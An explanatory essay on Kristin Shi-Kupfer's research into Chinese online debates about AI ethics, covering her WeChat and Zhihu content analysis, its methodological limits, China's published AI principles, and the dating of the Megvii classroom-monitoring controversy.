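# Kristin Shi-Kupfer on China's domestic debates about AI ethics

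## Shi-Kupfer's work and what counts as public debate in China

Kristin Shi-Kupfer is professor of Chinese studies at Trier University in Germany and a Senior Associate Fellow at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. Since about 2019, Shi-Kupfer has studied how people in China publicly debate AI ethics: which uses of AI are acceptable, who is responsible for harm, and how the technology affects people and society. The evidence comes mostly from Chinese social media, where scholars, companies and ordinary internet users (netizens) discuss these questions. The party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs) deletes some posts there and plants others. It also wants China to lead the world in AI, so it has a stake in how these debates turn out.

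Shi-Kupfer studied Chinese and political science at Trier, Fudan University in Shanghai and Henan University, and wrote a doctoral thesis at Bochum on spiritual and religious groups in China after 1978. From 2007 to 2011, Shi-Kupfer reported from Beijing for German-language media, including the Austrian magazine Profil and the Protestant press agency epd. Shi-Kupfer headed the research area on public policy and society at MERICS from 2013 until September 2020, according to the institute's profile *Kristin Shi-Kupfer*. Shi-Kupfer then became a professor at Trier.

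### The work on AI ethics

Shi-Kupfer has published little on China's domestic debates about AI ethics, and most of it is co-authored. The first piece, *What's hyped and what's real* (Shi-Kupfer and Mao 2020), is a thirteen-page policy brief on the state's ambitions for innovation and society's concerns about AI, published in a volume by a German expert group on innovation partnership with China. Her co-author, Yishu Mao, was soon afterwards at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science in Berlin. In the main study, *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) sorted several hundred posts from two platforms by author, topic, concern and recommendation.

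In January 2022 Shi-Kupfer's institute at Trier and MERICS began China Spektrum, a joint project that reports on debates inside China. Shi-Kupfer leads it with Katja Drinhausen of MERICS, and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation for Freedom, a German liberal foundation, funds it. According to the University of Trier's *China Spectrum* page, the first phase ran until December 2023 and the second from April 2024 to December 2025. The project aimed to give German officials, companies and others who deal with China a way into Chinese-language debates, through short, readable analyses of the positions that Chinese intellectuals, experts and entrepreneurs hold. Its three themes were visions of China's future, digital transformation, and China's role in the world. AI ethics is a small part of this work. Of the dozens of reports, commentaries and podcasts that Trier lists up to February 2025, only one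 has AI as its stated subject, a June 2023 study of the Chinese reception of ChatGPT.

Philosophers at the University of Trier invited Shi-Kupfer to give a guest lecture on 30 January 2024, *Dystopian Concerns and Engineered Excitement*, on Chinese online debates about AI and ethics. On 1 and 2 March the university held a conference on AI between East and West, *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen Ost und West* (2024). The programme listed a talk by Shi-Kupfer on Chinese perspectives on AI as seen on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and one by Mao comparing AI ethics in China, Germany and the EU, and the United States.

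Chinese studies at Trier has since joined LODinG, a five-year research network that Schwarzenbart (2024) announced in *Broadening the world's knowledge*. The network works on linked open data in the humanities, which means publishing research data so that computers can connect them. Shi-Kupfer co-authored a 2025 conference paper on controlled vocabularies as part of the network.

### What the word "debate" covers

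Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted posts as debate if they gave an opinion, and excluded purely factual news reports and advertisements for books and events. A post did not have to respond to anyone. A WeChat article stands alone, and answers under the same Zhihu question may not refer to each other. China Spektrum's analysts lay out the opinions they find on a question and also explain how each relates to the party-state's line.

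"Debate" here means a range of positions that anyone in China can read. It does not require free speech or the possibility that an argument could change policy. In MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), Rebecca Arcesati describes the limit more bluntly than Mao and Shi-Kupfer do, writing that Beijing oversees the debate on AI ethics and keeps it within strict bounds. The two descriptions are compatible, but readers who take "debate" to mean the kind found in a parliament or an open press will overestimate what the findings show.

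### Three platforms, and three things a post may be

Most of the evidence comes from three platforms, WeChat, Zhihu and Weibo, which differ in who writes there. WeChat is China's largest messaging app. *China's fragile online spaces for debate* (Drinhausen, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a China Spektrum report that Shi-Kupfer co-wrote, puts its monthly users at 1.3 billion. People and organisations use WeChat's public accounts to publish articles to subscribers, some as long as an academic paper. Mao and Shi-Kupfer regard the writers as mostly cultural elites who use the accounts to promote new ideas. Zhihu is much smaller, with 81 million monthly users in mid-2024. Most of its users are technology professionals, computer science students and other educated people, and more are men than women. Weibo, with 588 million monthly users, is a site for short public posts, where hot topics tend to break.

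A post about AI ethics on any of these platforms may be opinion guidance (an official effort, open or hidden, to steer what people say in public), honest inquiry by a scholar or professional, or conversation among ordinary users. Mao and Shi-Kupfer name all three possibilities but do not try to sort the posts they study into these categories.

Open guidance is easier to recognise than hidden guidance. In the summer of 2024, netizens revived the phrase "garbage time of history" to express gloom about the future, and articles by experts who followed the party line soon criticised the phrase and the people who used it. Some hidden guidance comes from hired commentators, known as the "50 cent party" after a rumour about their pay per post. Mao and Shi-Kupfer cite a 2017 study of these commentators by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who concluded that the government fabricates posts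 to distract people rather than to argue with them. If that is also true of AI, hired commentators are unlikely to write a long article on algorithmic bias. But Mao and Shi-Kupfer also cite research that finds public intellectuals doing guidance work, and a public intellectual is the kind of person who would write such an article.

Readers often cannot tell whether a post expresses its author's own views or official guidance. Most Zhihu users do not reveal who they are, and their professions are self-reported. WeChat posts usually name the author, but the motive is often unclear. For example, Lan Jiang, a philosophy professor at Nanjing University, published an article in the party-state outlet Guangming Theory arguing that brain–computer interfaces might bring "a new kind of hope for ethics". The article could be independent philosophy, official guidance, or philosophy that an editor chose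 because it suited the official mood. Mao and Shi-Kupfer classified posts by the author's profession wherever it was given, so a professor's article in a party-state outlet counts as academic. This is a reasonable way to identify who writes, but it makes their count of government voices a minimum.

In its 2017 plan for AI development, the State Council, China's cabinet, set both popular science and opinion guidance as tasks. The government also encourages scientists to explain their work on social media. This makes public debate about AI harder to identify, because a computer scientist who writes a reassuring article on WeChat may be both carrying out the plan and saying what he or she believes.

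### Whether a real range of opinion survives

When China Spektrum started, its founders claimed that it would show a "still diverse spectrum of opinion", in the words of MERICS's *Debates beyond the party line*. The claim predates the project, since Shi-Kupfer, Mareike Ohlberg and others wrote a MERICS study in 2017 on how online pluralism challenges official orthodoxy. A 2020 essay published by the British innovation foundation Nesta also made the claim about AI, calling it a Western misconception that China lacks debate on AI ethics.

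Mao and Shi-Kupfer support the claim with a case they date to 2018. The AI company Megvii drew wide criticism on Weibo for a demonstration video of a system that monitored pupils' faces and emotions in class. The Ministry of Education afterwards announced plans to regulate AI in schools. The case clearly shows people publicly objecting to a prominent Chinese company's use of AI. It is less clear whether their objections influenced the ministry, since eight departments jointly issued the document announcing the plans, and it dealt with educational apps in general. Criticizing a company is also safer than criticizing the state, and the party-state can use such criticism.

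In a 2024 case that involved the state more directly, the Ministry of Public Security and the internet regulator proposed a single online ID for citizens to use across all digital services. It would be voluntary at first. Well-known professors at Tsinghua and Peking universities objected that the ID would gather information about people's online behaviour in one place and might later become compulsory. Censors then removed their articles, so this real disagreement did not stay public, at least on the platforms where the professors had published.

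The strongest evidence against the claim comes from Zeng, Chan and Schäfer's *Contested Chinese Dreams of AI?* (2020). They analysed 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018, taken from WeChat and from People's Daily Online, the website of the party's newspaper. They sorted the articles into themes using a topic model, a program that groups words which tend to occur together, and measured tone by the ratio of positive to negative words. They expected WeChat to challenge the official account, but its articles were similar to those on the party's site. On both, companies and state bodies dominated, the main subject was AI's economic potential, the tone was strongly positive, and there was little critical debate.

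Mao and Shi-Kupfer accept this result but confine it to talk about AI in general, whereas they found the posts they studied by searching for "AI ethics" and "AI morality". The distinction has some merit, because a general sample of writing about AI consists largely of product launches, investment news and government plans, and a few hundred worried essays would barely affect its overall tone. The methods also differ. A ratio of positive to negative words can score an article as positive even when its last third is a warning, which a human reader would notice.

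The reply shows that the two studies do not contradict each other, but not that Chinese public discussion of AI is diverse. A search for "AI ethics" finds authors who already think that AI raises ethical problems, so the concern in the results is partly a product of the search. Mao and Shi-Kupfer's WeChat search also found much less material than the other study's. It returned fewer than 1,200 posts up to the end of 2020, before they removed duplicates and news. The two searches are not strictly comparable, but it seems safe to say that ethics was a small part of what Chinese readers saw about AI in those years. Mao and Shi-Kupfer can claim that the people who wrote about AI ethics disagreed with each other.

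Later research by others gives the reply some support. In *Affective counterpublics under constraint*, Zhang (2025) analysed 20,037 Weibo posts on AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025, also using a topic model and a measure of sentiment. Institutions promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and especially favoured satire. Zhang therefore found a gap between official and ordinary voices in a sample about ethics, using a method much like that of Zeng and colleagues. The platform and years also differed between the two studies, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the sample.

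Optimism about AI's economic benefits is less secure in China than it was in 2018. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025) describes a growing number of sceptics in Chinese media, policy, academia and science. They doubt that AI will bring the growth many expect, and they worry about jobs, safety and uncoordinated deployment. There is now some disagreement about the economic benefits, a subject on which Zeng and colleagues found almost none.

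### How the room for debate has changed

The rules have tightened since Mao and Shi-Kupfer collected their posts. Drinhausen and colleagues list ten regulatory measures and campaigns for 2024 alone. A revised state secrets law took effect in May with a new category of "work secrets", which may make it easier to punish people for sharing purely factual information. In October the authorities began a campaign against the puns and sound-alike words that internet users use to get past censors. A November campaign on problems with platforms' algorithms and a December notice on AI-altered short videos dealt directly with AI. Some of these measures respond to real complaints about scams, privacy or the protection of children, but the same campaigns also remove influencers and discussions that the party-state dislikes.

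In December 2024, censors erased speeches on the bleak labour market by two brokerage economists, Gao Shanwen and Fu Peng, almost as quickly as people forwarded them. Critical articles that economists wrote years earlier have also disappeared soon after someone reposted them. The authorities also investigated Zhu Hengpeng, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, over private remarks in closed WeChat groups.

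Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched retrospectively for posts dating back to 2014, so they could find only those that had not been removed by censors or the people who wrote them. They warn that search engines may have skewed their results, that people without internet access are missing, and that their keywords missed discussion of particular applications. They probably should have listed deleted posts as a limitation too.

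Drinhausen and colleagues still find a variety of views, but their judgement is more guarded than the language used in 2022. They describe the space for debate as lively but "quite tightly curated and close to the official line", especially on international affairs. They document tightening in rules and individual cases but don't count deleted posts over time, so how much opinion has disappeared is unknown.

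AI has not become a forbidden subject. In the March 2025 MERICS podcast *Controlled diversity*, Shi-Kupfer and Drinhausen discussed how Beijing manages online debate. MERICS listed AI's effect on the labour market among the political topics that Chinese users discuss, along with the retirement age and family planning. Gao and Fu had also talked about the labour market three months earlier, but they were describing the economy's performance under the present leadership, whereas a netizen who worries that machines will take people's jobs is blaming a technology.

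## What Chinese scholars, companies and internet users said about AI ethics up to 2020

Mao and Shi-Kupfer found that in posts from 2014 to 2020, Chinese internet users worried about machines taking their jobs, while scholars and technology companies wrote more about privacy, bias and who is liable when AI fails. Their article came out online in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, so the people they studied had driverless cars, medical software and science fiction in mind rather than essay-writing chatbots.

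### Collecting and sorting the posts

Mao and Shi-Kupfer searched separately for "AI ethics" and "AI morality", which Chinese writers sometimes use interchangeably, and took results dated up to 31 December 2020. For WeChat, they used Sogou, a search engine that covers articles on public accounts, and found 1,173 posts. They removed duplicates and everything that was not a written opinion, which left 395. For Zhihu, they began with the search engine Baidu, later added Sogou, and found 1,123 threads. They removed duplicates, threads with fewer than three answers, one-sentence questions, and answers that were very short or off-topic. That left 124 questions with three answers each, or 372 posts.

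They then did a content analysis, sorting the posts into fixed categories by written rules and counting the results. For each post they recorded the type of author, any foreign sources, the field of application, whether the author saw AI as a risk or an opportunity, and up to three reasons and three recommendations. The categories came from the international literature on AI ethics, which makes the Chinese posts easy to compare with debates elsewhere but could hide concerns missing from that literature.

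### Authors and their foreign sources

Researchers wrote 47.1% of the WeChat articles. Media outlets, especially those covering technology, wrote 18.2%, the technology industry 18%, the general public 6.3%, and government bodies and party-state media 6.1%. On Zhihu, the general public wrote 65.3% of the posts, people from industry 16.1% and academics 14%. People with a government background wrote only three posts (0.8%). Mao and Shi-Kupfer counted Zhihu users as general public if they were anonymous, unverified or gave no useful description. Given who uses Zhihu, some of them are probably engineers who did not say so.

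The most prolific account on WeChat was Tencent Research Institute, the social research arm of WeChat's owner, Tencent. From 2017 it published many articles on the ethical problems of AI and introduced Chinese readers to foreign principles and regulations, especially European ones. Civil society was almost absent. Mao and Shi-Kupfer found one environmental organisation on WeChat and no group that specialised in AI governance.

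Writers on WeChat drew heavily on foreign work: 30.1% cited American sources, 8.4% European ones and 28.9% both. The principles they cited most often were the Three Laws of Robotics, from Isaac Asimov's science fiction stories. They also often cited the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and some academics discussed how Chinese schools or hospitals might apply the guidelines. Zhihu users seldom cited formal sources and instead referred to *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, mostly to explain their fears.

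About 45% of WeChat articles and 65% of Zhihu posts discussed AI in the abstract, asking for example whether a machine can tell right from wrong or what AI means for human creativity. Healthcare was the most discussed specific field on WeChat, at 11.6%, largely because of a run of academic papers in 2020. Driverless cars followed at 9.1%, partly because authors liked to open with the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save in an unavoidable accident. Labour was the least discussed of the named fields on WeChat, at 4%, but the most discussed on Zhihu, at 16.4%.

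### Were ordinary users more afraid of AI?

At first sight, Zhihu posts focused on risk more often than WeChat articles did. Mao and Shi-Kupfer classed 38.7% of Zhihu posts as focused on risk, against 27.1% of WeChat articles. But 28.1% of WeChat articles made no assessment, often because they were academic papers that went straight to a philosophical question, compared with only 6.5% of Zhihu posts. The last two columns below leave out the posts and articles that made no assessment.

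| Assessment of AI | WeChat, all posts | Zhihu, all posts | WeChat, posts with an assessment | Zhihu, posts with an assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly a risk | 27.1% | 38.7% | 38% | 41% |
| Both risk and opportunity | 37.7% | 35.5% | 52% | 38% |
| Mainly an opportunity | 7.1% | 19.4% | 10% | 21% |
| No assessment | 28.1% | 6.5% | – | – |

Among posts that made an assessment, 37.7% on WeChat were pessimistic (27.1 divided by 71.9), compared with 41.4% on Zhihu (38.7 divided by 93.5). This gap of 3.7 percentage points is smaller than the 11.6-point gap among all posts. The platforms differed more in their share of optimistic posts, which was twice as high on Zhihu as on WeChat. About 90% of the WeChat posts that made an assessment mentioned a risk, either alone or beside a benefit, compared with 79% on Zhihu.

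Duan Weiwen, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one of the most prolific authors on WeChat, was among those who stressed risk, describing the spread of automated decision systems as "a social ethical experiment with a far-reaching impact". Tencent Research Institute took the middle position in 2018, writing that a new technology is neither good nor bad in itself and that ethical norms, laws and institutions can make it good. This view suits Tencent's commercial interests because the company sells the technology, but many academics on WeChat also held it.

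Zhihu users who took the middle position were often confident that people can control how AI develops. One user argued that AI benefits humanity as a whole but not every individual, because automation concentrates wealth in fewer hands. Some optimists on Zhihu expected humans and machines to complement each other, a hope expressed in 11.3% of Zhihu posts but only 2% of WeChat articles. One thought AI could take over repetitive teaching but never replace teachers, because education depends on human contact.

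### What people worried about

The two platforms differed much more in the subject of their worries. The table gives each concern's share on each platform.

| Concern | WeChat | Zhihu |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and legal status | 18.1% | 4.1% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 2.9% |
| Bias and discrimination | 16.1% | 4.7% |
| Humanity's future and human nature | 10.3% | 9.1% (probably a misprint) |
| Inequality | 8.7% | 9.4% |
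| Jobs | 8% | 11.7% |
| Human autonomy | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Systems nobody can explain | 5.6% | 2.3% |

Mao and Shi-Kupfer write that Zhihu users put special emphasis on the future of humanity, and they rank jobs second on that platform. The 9.1% share for humanity fits neither statement. However, the Zhihu shares in the table add up to only 54%, against 91% for WeChat, so the true figure for humanity may be much higher. Many Zhihu users, especially before 2018, feared that AI would surpass people and threaten humanity. Others, on both platforms, feared that machines would gradually replace human contact in care and teaching.

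Responsibility ranked first on WeChat partly because the category is broad. It covers whether a machine can be a moral agent, who is liable when it causes harm, and who owns what it produces. Mao and Shi-Kupfer acknowledge that the legal questions do not strictly belong to AI ethics, but included them because authors raised them so often. Some scholars were resigned to the loss of privacy. Liu Yibo, who works on social governance, predicted a "post-privacy era" in which privacy would remain only as an idea.

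Most of the examples of bias in writing on WeChat came from abroad, including Amazon's recruiting software, which favoured men, and a Google system that labelled dark-skinned people as apes. The only Chinese examples were commercial platforms that used algorithms to charge customers different prices. On Zhihu, the discussion of bias was mostly about two Microsoft chatbots, Tay and Little Ice, and users posted screenshots of the chatbots' racist or sexist remarks.

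Writers on inequality did use Chinese cases. Du Junfei, a sociology professor, described old people who lost access to services during the pandemic because they could not use the health code, a phone-based pass introduced by the authorities. Du also described a 94-year-old woman whose family had to carry her to a bank and lift her into position for its facial recognition system. So writers could criticise the effects of an official system, at least when they objected to exclusion rather than surveillance.

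Zhihu users often discussed inequality in Marxist terms. One argued that if AI eliminates human labour, workers will have no wages to spend and companies will have no customers, so capitalists would hold AI at a level "not too high or too low". Without capitalists, the user argued, everyone would own the machines, an elected body or AI itself would manage production, and people would work only because they wanted to. The user does not explain how capitalists would act together to hold AI back, which they would have to do because each company gains by replacing its own workers even if all companies lose customers as a result. Marxism is also the party's official doctrine, which probably makes it a safe language for complaints about wealth and power, including that of Chinese technology companies.

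### Regulation or self-improvement

Recommendations appeared in 63.5% of WeChat articles but only 14.2% of Zhihu posts. Length probably explains much of the difference, since WeChat articles are longer and have more room for proposals.

The most common proposal on WeChat, at 31.2% of recommendations, was that the state should set laws, regulations and standards. Another 16.4% were to divide the work among scientists, companies, officials, the media and the public. Self-regulation by companies made up 9.9%. Its supporters, mostly from technology companies, argued that internal ethics committees would protect society without stifling innovation.

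Zhihu users most often recommended personal adaptation, which made up 28.3% of recommendations there, compared with 4.8% on WeChat. One user advised people to learn some programming and quoted the ancient strategist Sun Tzu on knowing yourself and your enemy. Another wrote that change is eternal and people must evolve with it, an idea Mao and Shi-Kupfer connect with Daoism. They take such posts as a sign that culture shapes how people respond to AI.

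The numbers behind this are small, since only about 53 of the 372 Zhihu posts (14.2%) recommended anything. The published percentages fit a total of 53 recommendations, which would mean 15 for personal adaptation and eight for legal regulation. Mao and Shi-Kupfer also conclude that Zhihu's authors trusted company self-regulation less than WeChat's did, but this rests on a share of 5.7%, or three recommendations, too few to support any conclusion about trust.

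### How far the comparison can be trusted

Mao and Shi-Kupfer found 760 Zhihu threads through Baidu and later another 363 through Sogou, so Baidu had missed almost a third of the final collection. They searched WeChat only through Sogou, so they had no second engine with which to check what it missed. *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* (Lacy, Watson and colleagues, 2015) recommends that researchers test a search for recall (the share of relevant texts that it finds) and precision (the share of texts found that are relevant). Mao and Shi-Kupfer used a new WeChat account and searched Zhihu without logging in to avoid personalised results, but they report neither recall nor precision.

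Zhihu also places the answer with the most likes or replies first. If the sample used the top three answers under each question, it shows what readers approved of more reliably than what users typically wrote. Answers to the same question also share a subject, so a single question about unemployment can add three posts about jobs. The 372 posts therefore provide less evidence than 372 independent posts would.

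The keywords missed discussion of particular applications such as facial recognition, so the debate probably looks more philosophical than it was, and controversies in which people named the application but not AI may be missing. This gap also weakens Mao and Shi-Kupfer's argument that the anxiety on Zhihu contradicts the common view that Chinese people are more positive about digital technology than Westerners. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), in *Between security and convenience*, surveyed internet users in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that facial recognition was generally most accepted in China. Both results can be right, because a search for "AI ethics" is more likely to find worried authors, and someone can accept facial recognition while fearing for their job.

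The most serious weakness is in the coding. The two authors both coded 20 items from each platform, compared their results and reached agreement, but they do not report how often they agreed before discussing them. Lacy and colleagues ask for a separate reliability figure for every variable, corrected for chance agreement, and for a test sample that contains every category. Twenty items cannot meet that standard here, because at a rate of 14.2%, only about three of twenty Zhihu posts would include any recommendation, and there were eight categories of recommendation.

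After this check, each author seems to have coded one platform alone, although the wording isn't entirely clear. If so, any difference in how the two applied the rules would look like a difference between WeChat and Zhihu. This is especially likely for the assessments, because one coder might class an essay on whether machines can have morals as making no assessment, while another might class it as a warning. The shares of posts without an assessment, 28.1% and 6.5%, could differ partly for this reason. Giving both coders a random mix of posts from both platforms would have prevented the problem.

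Some findings are much more reliable. Deciding whether an author is a professor or cites an American source takes little judgement, and a gap as wide as 16.5% against 2.9% on privacy is unlikely to come from coding habits alone. Mao and Shi-Kupfer mostly compare platforms rather than professions, so it is less certain that the gap reflects a divide between elites and the public, as they believe. Academics wrote roughly 52 of the Zhihu posts, and it would have been useful to know whether they worried about privacy, like their colleagues on WeChat, or about jobs, like other Zhihu users.

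### Chinese journal articles from the same years

A review of academic writing offers a partial check on the WeChat results. Zhu (2022), in *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, searched China's main database of academic journals for "AI ethics" and limited the search to leading social science journals from 2011 to 2020. The search returned 328 articles, 289 of them from 2020. Zhu kept 262, of which only seven had an author from the natural sciences or engineering.

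Privacy was the most common concern, with 99 mentions, followed by equality with 95 and threats to human agency with 88. Responsibility, which ranked first on WeChat, had 58. Zhu counted legal questions separately, with 39 mentions, whereas Mao and Shi-Kupfer combined them with responsibility. Together the two had 97 mentions, about level with privacy. Unemployment was eighth, with 41. The journals therefore support the finding that scholars cared most about privacy, bias and responsibility and much less about jobs.

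On the theme of human agency, Zhu found scholars asking whether a person could marry an AI and what would happen if machines overtook human intelligence. Scholars' interest in these questions makes it less likely that science fiction explains the fears on Zhihu. Some of these scholars argued that Chinese people are less afraid of AI because Confucian, Buddhist and Daoist traditions do not put humans at the centre. Zhu regards this as unproven, and the frightened posts on Zhihu are evidence against it.

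The two studies agree closely on solutions. Proposals appeared in 166 of the 262 articles, or 63%, almost exactly the WeChat share. Structural reform, which included ethics review committees, audits of algorithms, and penalties for misuse, was the most common proposal, with 73 mentions. New legislation had 69 and ethical principles had 52, and Zhu concludes from this that scholars preferred binding law to voluntary guidelines. International cooperation came last with 23, and it was not a leading proposal on WeChat either. The two studies are not independent, however. Researchers wrote nearly half of the WeChat articles, some of which were academic papers, so the same people and even the same texts may be in both samples.

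Zhu also found that scholars took most of their examples of scandals from abroad. Fewer than half of the articles cited a real case, and those that did named Google 41 times, Facebook 32 times and Microsoft 21 times. ByteDance, the most frequently named Chinese company, came up eight times. Scholars mostly ignored Chinese controversies such as headbands that read pupils' brainwaves and the country's first court case over facial recognition. They wrote very little about the government's systems, including social credit and facial recognition surveillance.

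Zhu suggests that scholars may avoid domestic cases to stay out of trouble, or that journals may reject articles about them, but leaves the question open. Scholars may also have learned the subject from foreign literature and borrowed its examples. That could explain their use of Amazon and Google, and Chinese scholars did often criticise domestic shopping platforms for charging customers different prices. But foreign authors discuss state surveillance and social credit at length, so caution or censorship more likely explains Chinese scholars' silence on those topics.

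## Published principles and the interests of the state

While scholars were writing about privacy, bias and responsibility, the Chinese government, a research institute and several companies published plans and principles on the same subjects. There is no legal penalty for ignoring these plans and principles.

### The main texts

| Text | Who issued it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | State Council | An initial system of laws, ethical norms and safety assessment by 2025 and a comprehensive one by 2030; codes of conduct for developers |
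| Tencent's AI principles, 2018 | Tencent | AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable |
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with universities and companies | 15 principles on research, use and governance |
| Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI, June 2019 | Expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology | Harmony, fairness, inclusivity, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, agile governance |
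| Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, September 2021 | The same committee | Six basic requirements and 18 specific norms for managing, developing, supplying and using AI |

The 2017 plan has the most force because ministries and local governments answer to the State Council and must carry it out. It does not bind companies directly. Ganapini (2021), in *The Chinese Approach to AI*, lists the plan's three aims as international competition, economic development and social governance, the official term for managing society.

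The science ministry and Beijing's city government back the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. One of its 15 principles is caution in promoting applications that could greatly affect employment, which was a common worry on Zhihu but a rare one among scholars. The principle does not specify who should judge the effect.

The Governance Principles are the most official statement of China's approach, according to Arcesati (2021) in *Lofty principles, conflicting interests*, the PDF edition of the MERICS report *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*. Arcesati warns that familiar terms have different meanings there. "Human rights" does not imply liberal democratic values, and "societal security" means stability, with the party defining the common good. Arcesati also speculates that talk of harmony between humans and machines may be meant to prepare people for more monitoring, since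 the 2017 plan also calls for opinion guidance. Zeng Yi, a scientist who helped draft several of the texts, based a separate set of principles on the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy.

The committee issued the Ethical Norms on 25 September 2021, according to Kaushik (2021) in *AI Ethics*. Under the norms, people should be free to refuse an AI service or stop using it at any time, but someone who walks past a police camera can't do either.

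Tencent's principles were the most detailed that any Chinese company had published by 2021. They address the transparency of algorithms, but only Tencent decides whether it has kept to them.

### The argument about public concern

Mao and Shi-Kupfer argue that public discussion affects what becomes of such principles. Most of the argument is in their 2021 article, and a later China Spektrum report, MERICS's *Parteistaatliche Ambitionen treffen auf politische und soziale Herausforderungen* (2023), adds the point about political control.

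Mao and Shi-Kupfer argue that principles stay too general to guide companies or citizens until the public helps give them meaning. The state wants economic growth from AI and also wants political control. Online anger at a company can still push regulators to act, but the resulting rules do not limit the state's own use of AI. They conclude that AI development in China may continue, "but not without addressing concerns raised by Chinese society". Shi-Kupfer and Mao had already discussed this tension in their 2020 policy brief.

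### Who makes principles concrete?

Chinese regulators have made some principles concrete with little public involvement. In healthcare they treated AI as medical equipment, so they could adapt existing procedures. Arcesati found that by 2021 government bodies had issued about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria, some of them for devices that use deep learning. This approach covers safety and data security but not bias, which can make a system work less well for some groups of patients. Existing ethics committees in healthcare also have no authority over most developers, which are technology firms.

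The public seems to have had more influence on driverless cars. Fatal accidents in China and abroad caused wide discussion, and Arcesati thinks this made officials and companies pay closer attention to safety. In February 2020 the state planning agency lowered its market-share targets for such cars. Companies and research institutes wrote much of the technical detail, including China's first specification for information security in connected cars, an effort Baidu led. Such standards matter because engineers can test a product against them, which they can't do with a word like "harmony", but the companies that sell the products also help write the standards.

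The science ministry also encouraged cities to apply the principles in AI pilot zones, and it had announced 15 of these zones by March 2021. Shanghai set up a working group on governance, Chongqing planned preliminary ethical guidelines and work on privacy, and Hangzhou focused on standards for driverless cars and city management. Many of these initiatives were still plans or new committees when Arcesati wrote, so it was too early to judge their results.

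*China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) offers a rival explanation, in which Chinese policy on AI ethics emerges from exchanges within a fairly stable, government-led group of officials, academics and companies. The general public is not part of the group.

Mao and Shi-Kupfer therefore go too far when they write that giving principles practical meaning requires public engagement. Such engagement may still be necessary where regulators have no existing procedure to adapt, as with facial recognition. In 2019 a man sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had introduced face scans for entry, and he won. The science ministry had already listed respect for privacy among its eight principles, but a court still had to decide what a park could require of its visitors.

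### Growth, control and company incentives

In its 2017 plan, the State Council wanted ethical norms, but also "intelligent monitoring" for public security and AI that could "grasp group cognition and psychological changes". Arcesati argues that China's leaders see no contradiction between these aims, because they rank security and stability above privacy and individual rights. They can try to protect most people from harmful AI while using AI against Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang whom they treat as a terrorist threat. If Arcesati is right, stricter enforcement of the principles would not end this surveillance, because the official understanding of "societal security" already allows it.

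Companies have reasons both to publish principles and to ignore them. Publishing them can improve a company's reputation and help it avoid trouble with regulators. But the state is often a major customer as well as a regulator, and a company that refuses police work loses business and political goodwill.

Megvii, a Beijing company known for facial recognition, became a technical support unit for a police video laboratory in Xinjiang in 2017. In July 2019 it published six AI principles and set up an ethics committee, although one foreign expert listed as a member said he had never joined. The same month, it argued that it could not prevent others from misusing its technology. A Megvii executive also sat on the science ministry's AI governance committee. In December 2020 and January 2021 IPVM, a research firm that covers the surveillance industry, published new evidence that Megvii had developed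 software to detect Uighur faces. When IPVM asked Uniview, another surveillance company, about its software for tracking Uighurs, Uniview pointed to its own ethics code and panel, according to a note in the MERICS web edition.

Arcesati acknowledges that governments and companies elsewhere also fall short of their principles, but thinks the gap is wider in China because AI is central to how the party wants to govern.

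### Megvii's classroom cameras

Mao and Shi-Kupfer use the outcry over Megvii's classroom monitoring as their main example of online anger prompting a regulator to act, but the dates do not fit. They place the outcry in 2018, before the Ministry of Education's rules on educational apps.

*AI Startup Megvii Gets Knuckles Rapped over Class Monitoring Demo* (Zhao, 2019), published by the business news outlet Caixin on 3 September 2019, reported the outcry over a photo that had just gone viral. The photo showed Megvii's software analysing how often pupils raised their hands and whether they paid attention. In a Weibo post that did not allow comments, Megvii replied that the photo showed a product demonstration and that its education products were meant to keep campuses safe.

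China's Ministry of Education and seven other departments signed their rules, *教育部等八部门关于引导规范教育移动互联网应用有序健康发展的意见* (2019), on 10 August, more than three weeks before the September outcry, so the outcry cannot have caused them. The rules never mention AI or facial recognition.

The outcry may have prompted a promise instead. On 5 September, Lei Chaozi, a ministry official, said the ministry would limit and regulate facial recognition in schools and was asking experts to study it. *Top education authority pledges to limit use of facial recognition systems in schools* (2019), a report in the party-run Global Times, connects this promise with the Megvii picture. The BBC's *China to curb facial recognition and apps in schools* connects it with a trial at a university in Nanjing, which had also drawn criticism online. The promise and the app rules are easy to confuse because they became news on the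 same day.

Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom* describes an earlier controversy in September 2018, when a photo from a classroom camera spread on Weibo under the hashtag "Thank God I graduated already". Mao and Shi-Kupfer may have confused the two events, or they may mean an earlier Megvii video. Even if the outcry they describe did happen in 2018, the rules came many months later and did not deal with cameras.

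The ministry did respond to complaints about other problems. According to Zou (2019), in *Education Ministry issues rules for schooling apps*, students and parents objected to having to use too many apps, and to apps that collected personal information or contained pornography. The eight departments wrote that they would focus on problems the public felt strongly about. Their rules require app providers to get a guardian's consent to collect a child's data, which would also be relevant to some classroom AI. This is evidence that complaints can influence Chinese regulators, but not that anger about AI surveillance produced the rules.

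The face-swapping app ZAO is a better example. Users objected to its handling of their data almost as soon as it appeared in August 2019, and regulators quickly told its parent company to make changes. Authorities later required online services to label audio and video made with deep learning, and banned using the technology for fake news. According to Arcesati, these rules were apparently a reaction to ZAO. But the party-state had its own reason to act, since people could use the technology to make fake political videos.

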